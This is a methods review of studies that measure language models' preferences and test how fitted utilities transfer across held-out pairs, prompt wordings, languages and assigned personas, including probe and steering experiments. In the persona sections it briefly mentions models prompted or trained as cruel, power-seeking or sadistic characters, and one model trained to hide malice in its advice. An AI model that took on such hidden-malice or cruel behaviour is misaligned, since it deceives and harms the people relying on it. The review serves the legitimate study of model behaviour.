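High completeness also means less when the model could have fitted any data. *Theory as data compression* (2026) pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which tests how well a model can approximate invented datasets. A factor model with as many factors as contexts is not restrictive at all, so its completeness means little unless the researcher measures it on withheld contexts.

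### Which pairs, and in which order

Accuracy also depends on how far apart the two options in each test pair are in utility. If utilities in two contexts correlate at 0.5, the contexts agree on which option is better in 67% of random pairs. Agreement rises to 88% when the gap in one context is twice the typical size (two standard deviations) and falls to 56% when it is a quarter of the typical size. A researcher can therefore raise or lower accuracy substantially by choosing the pairs. Mazeika and colleagues' adaptive procedure tends to select pairs with similar utilities, which suits fitting but would make a hard test set.

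Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, held out 5% of the pairs in each of 28 fits, which covered seven models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, from 88.9% in the worst fit to 100% in the best. Averaged over models, accuracy was 98.6% for outcomes about lives saved among followers of different religions and 92.1% for policy proposals. The models may be less consistent about policies, or the policies may lie closer together in utility. Reporting accuracy separately for narrow, medium and wide utility gaps would separate the two explanations.

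The order of the options is a more serious problem, because a bias towards the first option can look like a preference core. Suppose a language model is indifferent between metaphors and word-sorting but picks the first option 70% of the time under every prompt. If the researcher always lists metaphors first, metaphors win 70% of runs in every context, and a summary fitted on some contexts predicts the winner correctly in all the others. These correct predictions reflect only the model's bias towards the first option. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes a direct check. An indifferent, unbiased model should give each label half of the choice probability, and a researcher with access to the model's output probabilities can see whether it does without sampling.

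Mazeika and colleagues show each pair in both orders, as do Zhou and Ackerman, while Gilg and colleagues randomize the order. Randomizing removes order bias on average, but some items will still come first more often than others by chance. If every context reuses the same random orders, those items gain a small advantage in all of them. Drawing new orders for each context prevents this shared bias.

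Showing both orders also has a drawback, because order bias can make a utility gap look smaller than it is. Suppose the true gap is 0.5 and coming first adds 2 to an item's utility. The better item wins 92% of the time when it comes first and 18% when it comes second, or 55% overall, which looks like a gap of only 0.21. A context with a strong order bias then looks like one with weak loadings. Adding a first-place bonus for each context to the Bradley-Terry formula fixes this, because the fit then estimates the bonus separately from the utilities.

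### What a factor model has to beat

Mazeika and colleagues compared their correlations with those of random utilities drawn from a normal distribution. That comparison rules out arbitrary rankings, but almost any sensible rule, such as "prefer harmless outcomes to harmful ones", would pass it. A factor model should be compared with three harder baselines.

The most important baseline is the average utility across the fitted contexts. Zero-shot prediction with the average loading gives nearly the same result. In the worked example, the three templates' utilities for metaphors average 1.53, which is exactly the zero-shot prediction. The factor model may do slightly better by discarding noise, but otherwise it can beat the average only by using anchor choices or some knowledge of the new context.

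When the new contexts are personas, the default assistant's utilities are a natural second baseline, because a persona may resemble the default assistant more than it resembles an average over personas that include villains and slackers. Gilg and colleagues used this baseline.

The third baseline uses only the text of the items. The researcher trains a program to predict the fitted utilities from the wording of each task, then applies it unchanged to the new context. Gilg and colleagues built theirs on a text-embedding model, which turns a passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They point out that such a baseline can pick up some evaluation of the tasks, because it is trained on the same utilities. This makes it hard to beat. It is also the obvious baseline for new items, which have no utilities to average.

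Any baseline that can use the anchor choices should get them too. Otherwise the factor model may win only because it saw more data.

### Counting contexts

Suppose a researcher withholds seven contexts, decides in advance what counts as a good prediction, and finds that all seven pass. If 35% of all contexts would fail, the chance that seven random ones all pass is 0.65⁷, or about 5%. So the researcher can say with 95% confidence only that no more than 35% of contexts would fail. If 20 out of 20 pass, that limit falls to 14%, and reaching 5% takes 59 out of 59. Collecting more choices in each context makes the verdict on that context more reliable but doesn't lower these limits, which depend on the number of contexts tested.

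Error bars that ignore variation across models and prompt wordings can become less reliable with more data. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge which of two chatbot replies was better in 4,676 matches, using five wordings of the prompt. Messing took the average over all fifteen combinations of judge and wording as the true value, then simulated a researcher who uses one combination and computes an ordinary 95% interval. These intervals did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time. The extra matches narrowed the interval around the average for that one combination, which can differ from the average over all fifteen.

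*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits utilities to 500 concepts and estimates its uncertainty by randomly resampling those concepts 1,000 times. The resulting error bars show how much the result might change with other concepts, but not with other prompts. For a leave-context-out test, the researcher should resample whole contexts, each with all its choices.

The 35% figure also assumes that the seven contexts are a random sample, which they almost never are. Nobody has a list of all possible prompts to draw from, and templates written by the same people tend to be phrased similarly. If the prediction errors of fifty such templates correlate at 0.5, they estimate the average error about as precisely as two independent templates would. Gilg and colleagues chose personas that were unlike one another. This is a tougher test than using similar personas, but it still doesn't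 support a percentage for personas in general. Drawing prompts from logs of real use, or having many people write them independently, would come closer to a random sample.

### How much of the variation belongs to the items

Generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, splits the variation in a set of scores by source. Applied to a table of utilities, it separates each item's average over contexts, its departure from that average in each context (the interaction of item and context), and noise from run to run. The context averages again drop out.

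The item share is the part of the variation in utilities that comes from the item averages. It limits how well anyone can predict choices in a new context without information about that context. If there is no noise and the item share is 50%, the utilities of two random contexts correlate at 0.5, so one context correctly predicts 67% of the pairs in the other. The average of ten contexts predicts about 74%, and the average of infinitely many predicts 75%.

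The worked example shows how this decomposition differs from a factor model. Across the three templates, the item averages account for 93% of the variation. Adding the persona with its loading of −0.4 cuts that share to 44%, but a single factor still accounts for the whole table. The decomposition measures how much of the preferences stays the same across contexts, and the factor model tests whether the rest follows a simple pattern. Owen and Perry describe how crop scientists combine the two, typically by removing the effects of plant variety and place from the yields and then looking for factors in what remains. A researcher doing this with preferences would have to compute the item averages from the fitted contexts alone.

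Messing's version of the method also helps in planning a study. The variance due to prompt wording falls in inverse proportion to the number of wordings, and the variance due to items falls as items are added. Repeated runs reduce only run-to-run noise. He therefore recommends a small pilot with a few wordings, items and runs to find the largest source of variance before spending the rest of the budget.

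All these shares depend on which contexts the researcher includes. Messing analysed a multiple-choice exam for language models with four wordings of the prompt, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies broke off early. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70%. Messing excluded the fifth wording on the principle that all wordings must measure the same thing. That principle is easy to apply to an exam, but with preferences it is less clear whether a prompt that reverses a model's choices is a faulty question or a real context. A researcher who drops such prompts after seeing the answers will always find a large core, so the researcher should fix the list of contexts before collecting any choices.

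## New pairs, wordings and languages: tests with forced choices

Nearly all published held-out tests of language models' preferences hold out pairs of items and keep the context fixed. Nobody appears to have published a test on held-out wordings or languages, even for the simplest model, which has one utility per item and no factors.

The data for such a test already exist. *Mind the Gap* asked models about every ordered pair of 16 values, such as privacy and security, in five templates that differed only in phrasing, for a total of 1,200 questions. It then pooled the templates so that no single phrasing would dominate the result. The same answers could have been used to fit estimates on four templates and predict choices in the fifth, with each template left out in turn.

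The evidence on new wordings and languages is indirect so far. Some researchers fit utilities separately in each context and correlate them, and others measure how much rewording a question changes a model's answers.

### New pairs in a familiar context

Several later studies copy the design of Mazeika and colleagues. Mazeika's team tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones on 500 outcomes, asking each model about each selected pair 20 times, ten in each order. The NeurIPS version of their paper gives the default number of pairs as 2N log₂N for N outcomes. For 500 outcomes, that is about 9,000 pairs, or 7% of those possible, and about 180,000 answers per model.

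Their adaptive program starts with random pairs in which every outcome appears equally often. It then favours pairs whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons and pairs with similar utilities.

Mazeika and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of pairs left out of the fit in which the model's majority choice was the outcome with the higher utility. Accuracy rose with the models' scores on MMLU (correlation 0.76), a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects that they used to measure scale. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached 92.0%. As a control, they fitted utilities to a simulated chooser that answers at random, and accuracy was 50.3%.

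Mazeika and colleagues also report confidence, the share of answers for the leading option in a pair, averaged over pairs. The random chooser's confidence was 58.7%, about what twenty tosses of a fair coin give. GPT-4o's was 90.3%, so most of its pairs had a clear winner. The 8% of majority choices that its utilities mispredicted could be near-ties or clear preferences that no single ranking can reproduce.

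The difficulty of the test depends on how the researchers chose the test pairs, which the first version of the paper, from February 2025, does not describe. The NeurIPS version specifies only that accuracy was measured on held-out pairs. If these came from the adaptive program, 92% understates how well the utilities would predict a random pair. But 92% is less impressive if the researchers sampled randomly from all 124,750 pairs, because many of the test pairs would then be as lopsided as a kayak against an asteroid that devastates the Earth.

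Another experiment in the same paper has a more explicit split. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to choose as a simulated assembly of US citizens would. They wrote 12,746 questions about 373 outcomes, used 80% for training and kept 20% for testing. Agreement with the assembly's majority on the test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They appear to have split the data by question, in which case each outcome would have appeared in about 55 training questions. The test questions would then be new pairings of familiar outcomes, making this another held-out pair test, although the abstract describes the result as generalizing to new scenarios.

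The fit also depends on asking in both orders. When Mazeika and colleagues averaged the two orders, held-out accuracy improved markedly across a wide range of models. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o always picked whichever was listed as option A. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000, and always took the car when the sum was $1,000. They conclude that "always pick A" is how the model expresses indifference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned towards B in the same kind of case.

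A fixed bonus for option A would produce the same pattern, because it would decide the choice only when the two outcomes were about equally attractive. Averaging over the two orders would then hide any mild preference for the car or the money.

Results for newer models are similar. Zhou and Ackerman report an average of 94.4% on held-out pairs across seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* tests its rankings on fifty random 90/10 splits of the comparisons. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to choose between 144 classroom scenarios, presenting each of the 10,296 possible pairs ten times. The fitted utilities matched 92.79% of the model's majority choices, and only 0.22% of the sampled triplets contained a circular preference.

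Autenrieth describes no held-out pairs, so his 92.79% measures fit. Held-out pairs would probably have given a similar figure, because the fitted model has only 288 parameters (a centre and a spread for each scenario) and 10,296 pairs to constrain them, which leaves it little room to fit noise. His scenarios should also have been easy to rank. For each of 48 teaching principles, he wrote one scenario that followed the principle, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it, so many pairs set good teaching against bad.

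All these figures come from one question template per study, apart from the swapped order.

### The same outcomes in seven languages

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether utilities survive changes that ought not to matter. They tried five kinds of change on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini:

- They translated the question and the outcomes from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
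- They altered capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors.
- They rephrased the question, for example from "Which option do you prefer?" to "Which of these choices would you select?"
- They replaced the labels A and B with others, such as Red and Blue, One and Two, or X and Y.
- They put the question after a software-engineering task from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports. The prompt contained the report, the code and the model's own attempt at a fix.

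They fitted a separate set of utilities for each version and computed the correlation between each pair of sets. They show the results in colour-coded grids and describe the correlations as strong or high for both models in every check.

They do give a figure for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's replies are. Each model's utilities at different temperatures correlated above 0.99, so by the arcsine formula two temperature settings disagree on fewer than one pair in 22. GPT-4o's utilities moved more when they changed the number of runs per question. Some of the difference between two languages is therefore probably sampling noise, and fitting utilities to the English questions twice, with fresh answers each time, would show how much.

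The method can detect a large change of context. When the same researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various politicians, the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, which means they agreed on 94% of pairs. The utilities of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13, which means they agreed on 54% of pairs, close to chance.

None of these checks is a leave-context-out test, although the language check comes close. The English utilities were fitted without the Arabic choices, so a high correlation between the two sets of utilities means that the English ranking would have predicted the Arabic ranking. But the check compares the English utilities with fitted Arabic utilities, not with the Arabic choices. If the model were inconsistent in Arabic, its Arabic utilities might predict only 80% of held-out Arabic choices and still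 correlate well with the English ones. The correlation could also be high if the model kept its ranking in another language but answered far less decisively, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

A proper test would also pool the languages in the fit. If any two of the seven languages' sets of utilities correlate at 0.9, the average of six predicts 89% of the pairs in the seventh, compared with 86% for a single language. A factor model would have to beat 89%.

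Another model's utilities would be a useful baseline. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models become more alike as the models get larger. GPT-4o in Arabic may therefore agree with GPT-4o in English mostly on things that any large model would agree on, such as that asteroid strikes are bad. If Llama's English utilities predicted GPT-4o's Arabic choices nearly as well as GPT-4o's own English utilities did, we would learn little about GPT-4o in particular from its stability across languages.

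In a second measurement for the software-engineering check, the researchers revealed a task description in ten steps and tracked the utilities of seven randomly chosen outcomes. They call the drift minimal. For GPT-4o-mini, the fitted slopes ran from −0.06 to 0.07. If those slopes are per step, the steepest moved an outcome by about 0.6 over the task, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3. That could reverse the model's preference between two outcomes with similar utilities, but not between two with very different utilities.

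Other work finds less stability across languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' answers to moral questions across languages and found systematic differences that neither translation nor the questions' original language could explain. Models generally did best in English, even on questions originally written in Chinese. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences, was the most prominent kind in every language except Hindi. Moral benchmarks score answers against a key, so lower scores in a language may partly reflect a weaker command of it. Moral questions are also harder to agree on than those about kayaks and asteroids.

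### How much wording matters

To judge whether an effect of wording is large, a researcher needs something to compare it with, and recent studies have made different comparisons.

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of wording and persona in *The Unsampled Truth*. They gave two personality questionnaires to 13 small open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The models rated each statement on a five-point scale. The researchers used five personas and wrote five equivalent versions of each of four parts of the prompt: the persona's description, the task instruction, the statement and the answer symbols. Crossing these gives 5⁵, or 3,125, prompts per statement for each model.

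They read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output. To compare two prompts, they calculated how far probability would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one prompt's answer probabilities into the other's. If the model puts all the probability on 4 under one prompt, and 80% on 4 and 20% on 5 under the other, the distance is 0.2 steps. On the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire of 44 statements, the average distance between prompts with the same meaning ranged from 0.50 steps (Ministral 3 3B) to 1.05 steps (Qwen3 0.6B). In most models, changes to the task instruction and the answer symbols shifted the answers more than paraphrases of the persona or the statement did.

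They then divided the explained variation between the persona and the four parts of the wording. For most models and most statements, wording accounted for more than half of it. The gap between wording and persona was smaller in larger models but remained at 14 billion parameters.

That threshold of one half is low, because the calculation compares the sum of four wording components with a single persona component. If all five mattered equally, wording's share would be 80%. At 50%, the average wording component has a quarter of the persona's influence. The personas may also have been weak. Schwager and colleagues took them from an existing dataset and concede that the descriptions may contain too little about personality to make the answers differ.

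More importantly for prediction, they also found that much of the variation came from interactions between the parts of the prompt. Knowing how the letters A to E and a certain instruction each affect the answers is therefore not enough to predict their combined effect. Researchers who leave single components out of the fit should also leave out combinations of them.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared wording with the differences between models. They put ten questions from international surveys of values to 12 models. Each question came with 30 system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, in a neutral, a friendly or a combative tone and with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being". They also repeated one prompt with ten random seeds to measure sampling noise. For each model and question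 they computed

$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

where the three terms are the standard deviations of the answers across seeds, across prompts and between models.

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%) and reached 5.56 in the worst case. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions. Nguyen and Ahmad also placed each model on a two-dimensional map of cultural values they had built from the answers of people in 88 countries. A change of tone alone moved Mistral 7B by 2.41 units, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the map. Qwen2.5 3B moved by at most 0.11 units.

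A ratio above 1 does not necessarily mean that a model's answers are unstable. If twelve models all answer close to 8 on a ten-point scale, with a spread of 0.5 between them, a model that varies by 0.6 across wordings has a ratio above 1, even though its answer is always about 8. The calculation also overstates the ratio for GPT-4o. Nguyen and Ahmad switched off random sampling for the open models when they varied the wording, but left it on for GPT-4o, so its spread across wordings already includes sampling noise, and the formula adds that noise again.

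Some of the instability is real, however. In one study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10, at settings meant to remove randomness. Of 29 usable prompts, 25 produced an answer other than its most common one, and the standard deviation was 1.23 points.

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, also compared the effect of wording with that of the choice of model, and reached the opposite conclusion. They asked nine open models to write out a traveller's probability of flying to each of 300 US airports, and did the same for restaurants and products. They measured the difference between two lists by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical lists. Llama models of different sizes differed by 0.36 to 0.50, whereas changing the traveller's description, the circumstances or the season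 shifted one model's list by 0.13 to 0.33. These changes alter the meaning of the prompt, so a paraphrase should matter less.

Nguyen and Ahmad's twelve models gave similar answers to many survey questions, while Huang and colleagues' Llama models rarely agreed on the five most likely destinations. Compared with the differences between models, the same sensitivity to wording would therefore look larger in the first study than in the second. Neither comparison measures how much of one model's ranking stays the same under a new wording, which is what matters for a preference core.

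Blumer and colleagues came closest to measuring it, and ran the only one of these wording studies that uses forced choices between two items. They started from "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and had a language model paraphrase it ten times, then repeated this until they had 50 prompts. For names, numbers and invented cities, they arranged 200 items of each kind in a random ring and compared each item with its two neighbours, in both orders, under every prompt. They ran these 20,000 comparisons per category on five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini.

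Some preferences persisted on average over the prompts. Depending on the model, the larger number was chosen 70% to 79% of the time, and the name more popular among babies born in 2020 was chosen 65% to 75% of the time. Other preferences varied with the model and the kind of item. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first-listed name 82% of the time, while three of the other models did so 48% to 52% of the time. With invented cities, GPT-5 Mini picked the first-listed one only 39% of the time.

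Sampling noise cannot explain all of the differences between prompts. Each prompt has 400 answers, so the measured win rate of the larger number, for example, is accurate to within about five percentage points. Gaps between prompts that are larger than this are probably real. The margin is wider for rarer features, because fewer pairs differ in them.

The ring design rules out a useful test on held-out pairs. If a researcher removes one pair, the only remaining link between its two items runs through the other 199 comparisons, and their errors add up. The data would suit a test on held-out wordings well, though. A researcher could compute each pair's win rate under 40 of the prompts and use it to predict the choices under the other ten. Holding out prompts from the last round of paraphrasing would be a harder test than holding out a random ten, if the later paraphrases differed more from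 the original question.

### Why GPT-4o looks steady in one study and shaky in another

GPT-4o appears both in Mazeika and colleagues' robustness checks and in Nguyen and Ahmad's survey, so differences between models cannot be the whole explanation. The items probably matter more. Suppose that rewording a question moves each item's utility by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the items' underlying utilities have a standard deviation of 1, their utilities under two wordings correlate at 0.8, and the wordings agree on 80% of pairs. If adding catastrophes and windfalls to the list raises the standard deviation of the underlying utilities to 3, the correlation rises to 0.97 and agreement to 93%, even though rewording affects each item as much as before.

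Mazeika and colleagues' list includes both global disasters and pet parrots. The names and numbers in Blumer and colleagues' study don't span a comparable range, and nobody would call a model inconsistent for preferring Emma one day and Anna the next. The size of the wording change doesn't explain the difference between the two studies, since "Which of these choices would you select?" is as mild a paraphrase as most people would write.

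A combative tone, or an instruction to answer as a citizen of the world, is closer to a new persona than to a paraphrase, which may help explain Nguyen and Ahmad's results. Their study and that of Schwager and colleagues also used ratings rather than forced choices. If replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with the letters A to E raises every rating by half a step, the distance between the two prompts is large but the ranking of the statements is the same. Such a shift cancels in a forced choice between two items, but shifts that differ from one statement to the next would not. The published distances combine both kinds.

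Schwager and colleagues' results are probably unstable partly because their models are small. The largest has 14 billion parameters, and Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rises with scale. But Blumer and colleagues found that wording also affected results in models released well after GPT-4o.

A leave-wording-out test would therefore probably give high accuracy on a list like Mazeika and colleagues' and much lower accuracy on baby names, and neither result would be wrong about the model. The test would be more informative if most of its items came from a range where people would want to know the model's preference.

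### What a forced choice can and cannot show

Asking each forced-choice question in both orders controls for a model's habit of favoring one position, separately in each wording, which free text doesn't allow. Forced choices take little compute to repeat in many contexts, so the missing tests on wordings and languages mostly require analysis and a moderate amount of compute. Fitting all seven of Mazeika and colleagues' languages at their default rate takes about 1.3 million one-letter answers per model.

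Refusals complicate forced-choice tests. In Nguyen and Ahmad's survey, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every prompt, and AceGPT 7B, an Arabic-language model, declined others, some only when prompted in certain tones. If a model refuses to choose between a pair in the withheld context, there is no choice to predict. Dropping the pair raises the score if the model refuses where its preferences are least settled, while counting the refusal as an error lowers the score for something the utilities were never meant to predict. Reporting the refusal rate in each context next to the accuracy would at least let readers see the problem.

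Forced choices also measure what a model picks when it has to choose from options someone else has written. When Mazeika and colleagues asked free-form questions, even the largest models named their highest-utility option only somewhat more than 60% of the time, though this is harder than choosing between two options.

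## New personas: tests with assigned characters

Personas are the hardest forced-choice contexts to predict from other contexts. Rewording or translating a question leaves the model in its usual role, but assigning it a persona can reverse its preferences.

The average of several contexts should predict choices in a left-out language better than any one context does, but it can do worse when the left-out context is a reversed persona. Suppose the utilities of six personas correlate at 0.3 with one another and at −0.15 with those of a seventh. By the arcsine formula, the utilities of any one of the six correctly predict 45% of the seventh's choices between random pairs, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The average of all six predicts 43%, because averaging brings out the preferences that the six share and the seventh reverses. Collecting more choices from the six would not help.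 Researchers who assign characters to models that play economic games run the same risk.

### Seven personas and 6,000 tasks

Gilg and colleagues ran the most direct test so far. They used two openly available models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B, and 6,000 tasks from five public collections, which include real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. Each model chose which of two tasks to complete, and the researchers fitted utilities to its choices in the same way as Mazeika and colleagues.

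They then predicted the utilities from the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of each task prompt and fitted a linear predictor, known as a probe:

$$\hat{u} = w \cdot x + b$$

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. They fitted the weights on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 more to decide how heavily to penalize large weights, and kept the last 1,000 for testing.

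On new tasks, the predicted utilities correlated with the fitted ones at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen, which corresponds to putting 83% and 89% of task pairs in the same order. The researchers also sorted the tasks into 14 topics, such as coding and fiction, and left out one topic at a time. The correlations then fell to 0.834 and 0.872, or 81% and 84% of pairs. The probes beat the baseline built on a text-embedding model in both tests, and by more on new topics.

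In a follow-up on Gemma, the researchers removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a second probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The later probes predicted new tasks from the training topics almost as well as the first one did, but on withheld topics accuracy collapsed after the first removal. The later probes had relied on features specific to the training topics, which only the test on withheld topics revealed.

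For the personas, Gilg and colleagues measured Gemma's utilities for 500 tasks under fifteen persona prompts and under no persona prompt. They grouped personas with similar utilities and chose a varied set of six:

- Aura, an AI that claims to have experiences of its own
- a mathematician
- a strategist who wants power
- a contrarian
- a slacker
- an evil character called Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty

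The default assistant, with no persona prompt, made seven.

A factor model can summarize a table like this one, with 16 personas and 500 tasks. The table's first two components captured 52% of the variation, but would have captured less than a fifth if the utilities had been unrelated. The researchers used this analysis to choose personas, not to predict any withheld ones.

They measured the final seven personas again on all 6,000 tasks. Most pairs had weak positive correlations. The highest was 0.51, between the mathematician and the strategist, and the lowest was −0.27, between the slacker and the evil persona.

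The transfer test applied a probe trained on one persona to activations recorded under another. The baseline copied the first persona's utilities. The probe beat this baseline for all 42 ordered pairs of different personas. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the assistant's, so copying the assistant's utilities ranks about 45% of option pairs correctly. The assistant-trained probe reached a correlation of +0.243, or about 58% of option pairs, which is still a poor prediction. Across all 42 persona pairs, the probe's correlation averaged about 0.44, or 65% of option pairs.

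A probe's accuracy on its own persona was a poor predictor of how well it transferred to other personas. The contrarian's probe was the least accurate on its own persona but transferred best, while the slacker's was the most accurate on its own persona but transferred worst.

The probe beat the baseline for every persona partly because the chosen personas were also dissimilar, which makes copying the old utilities a weak baseline. With the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Gemma's utilities correlated at 0.975 with those it had without any prompt. Copying would easily beat the probe there, since the probe reaches only 0.867 even for the persona it was trained on. The old utilities are enough unless the new persona is very different, in which case a probe is useful.

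### Activations from the withheld persona

The researchers applied the assistant-trained probe, with its weights unchanged, to activations from the evil persona, Damien Kross. They recorded these activations with Kross's description placed before each task, so the activations reflect how the description affects the model's processing of that task. The probe uses none of Kross's choices, but it does use a separate measurement under his persona for every task.

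A factor model fitted to choices has no such measurements and must rely on an assumed loading or on anchor choices. The probe's success shows that the activations contain information about the new persona's preferences, but not that the other personas' choices would have been enough to predict those preferences.

Gilg, posting as gilg_oscar, explains in an online comment on the project that each of the probe's scores depends on the activations from a single task. The probe is therefore at least not detecting a decision the model has already made between two options.

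On the evil persona, the simplest version of anchored prediction, with the assistant's utilities as the only factor, would have reached a correlation of at most +0.146, or 55% of pairs predicted correctly. The best loading reverses the sign of the utilities. Because the relation is so weak, a researcher would need around 300 random anchor pairs to get the sign right 95% of the time, or about 50 if the assistant's utility gap in each pair were twice the typical size. The probe did slightly better without any anchor pairs, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give for their commercial models.

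More factors might close the gap. A villain could reverse the assistant's preference about harm while keeping its preference for short tasks, and one loading can't represent both. Gilg and colleagues found similar evidence in activations when they tested their first three probe directions on twenty persona prompts. The first two predicted utilities about equally well, with median correlations of 0.58 and 0.55. The third averaged about 0.50 for personas with positive values but only 0.16 for prompts that explicitly inverted the model's usual preferences. They conclude that the shifts caused by personas need at least two dimensions.

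A fairer baseline for the probe is a predictor that also gets the persona prompt. The researchers built one from the text-embedding model and compared the two on 500 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless version. They added a completed reply to each task and scored the whole conversation. With the assistant, both predictors scored harmful tasks lower than harmless ones. Under the evil persona, the probe's average difference (harmful minus harmless) rose from −4.52 to +1.15. The text-based predictor's rose from −3.23 to −1.01, so it still scored harmful tasks lower on average.

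That reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only when the probe used activations from after the reply. With activations from before the reply in Gemma, and from either point in Qwen, the difference shrank towards zero but did not change sign. The predictions for the seven personas used activations from before the reply, which may partly explain why those for the evil persona stayed so weak.

These researchers came closest to a proper leave-persona-out test when they compared training sets of 2,000 tasks, drawn from either one persona or four, by predicting a persona outside the training set. With four personas instead of one, the average correlation rose from 0.49 to 0.71, and the share of pairs predicted correctly rose from 66% to 75%. A researcher with a fixed number of tasks should therefore spread them over more personas. A good baseline for the probe in this test would be the average utilities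 of the four training personas, corrected with a few anchor choices from the held-out persona.

### Do the personas share anything underneath?

On one view of language models, a single agent with its own preferences plays every persona. If the default assistant were close to that agent, the predictions of a probe trained on any persona should be skewed towards the assistant's preferences.

Gilg and colleagues checked this on the 30 ordered pairs of personas that exclude the assistant. On average, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the training persona's utilities, at 0.43 with the target persona's, and at 0.38 with the assistant's. So the probes' predictions lean heavily towards the persona they were trained on. The researchers then removed the part of the predictions that the training and target personas' utilities could explain. What remained most resembled the mathematician's utilities,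 followed by the assistant's, though Aura's and the strategist's were too close to the assistant's to separate. They found no fixed set of preferences, independent of persona, towards which all the predictions drifted.

This analysis can't settle whether the personas share a preference core. If every persona had the same mild dislike of tedious tasks, that dislike would be part of the target persona's utilities, and the researchers would have removed it before looking for an attractor. The table of correlations between personas is better evidence. Most of the correlations are positive but weak, so any core shared by these seven personas would be small. A broader sample, with fewer characters chosen for their differences, would probably show a larger one.

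Another worry is that the probe mostly measures how well a task fits the persona prompt rather than preference. This distinction makes little difference when predicting choices under a prompt, because a model that follows the villain's description will choose as the villain would. It does matter for personas that come from training, where there is no prompt to follow.

The researchers' main reply is a steering experiment. While the model ran, they added the probe's weights to its activations at the words of one task and subtracted them at the words of the other. Averaged over the six personas, the chance that the model chose a task rose from about 5% with the strongest steering against it to about 95% with the strongest steering towards it. The evil persona could be steered into choosing harmless tasks. They argue that if the weights only strengthened obedience to the prompt, steering should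 have moved this persona towards the harmful task every time.

That rules out a general boost to obedience. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the weights mark a task as the one the prompt asks for, because marking the harmless task this way would also make the model choose it. The researchers acknowledge that they have not ruled out every explanation based on following instructions.

Their other evidence is harder to explain away. They gave the model conflicting tastes, such as a love of mathematics and a dislike of cheese, and then offered it a mathematics problem about cheese. The prompt doesn't specify which taste should take priority, but changes in the probe's scores correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.86 and 0.88 in two versions of the experiment. Steering also worked almost as well when they moved the persona prompt to an earlier message.

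Results on personas created by training are mixed. A probe from the original model beat copying on all eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained to take on a character, such as a sarcastic or loving one. For a version trained to hide malice in its advice, the correlation was −0.14 with copying and 0.25 with the probe. However, these results come from the best layer for each persona, and picking that layer requires the withheld persona's utilities.

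Gilg and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to be a sadist, and probes did not transfer between it and the assistant. The assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe at +0.05 with the assistant's, although each worked well on its own persona. They suggest that a larger model may keep its personas' preferences more separate, but they tested only one such model. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the internal direction for a trait such as assertiveness differs from persona to persona, so probes may get worse as a model moves away from its default role. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), training ties models only loosely to that role.

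### Why a small persona share can hide a reversal

Researchers can also judge how much personas matter by calculating the share of the variation in a model's answers that personas explain. Published shares range from under 4% to over 90%, mostly because the studies calculate different things.

The lowest figure comes from Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Measure what Matters*. They wrote descriptions of police officers and had models answer as those officers in a situational judgment test, which describes a difficult situation and offers several reasonable responses. Each of the six options expressed one personality trait, such as honesty or agreeableness. They asked each question five times per persona and kept the most frequent answer, for 150,000 answers in all. The persona explained 3.75% of the variation, the scenario explained 38.93%, and the remaining 57.32% was unexplained.

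Yost and colleagues' calculation counts only a persona's average tendency over all scenarios. If one officer is stricter than another in traffic stops and more lenient in mental health crises, that difference is counted in the remainder. They therefore call the persona share a conservative lower bound. They add that the remainder can't be mostly random noise, since only 5.3% of the questions had a tie for the most frequent answer.

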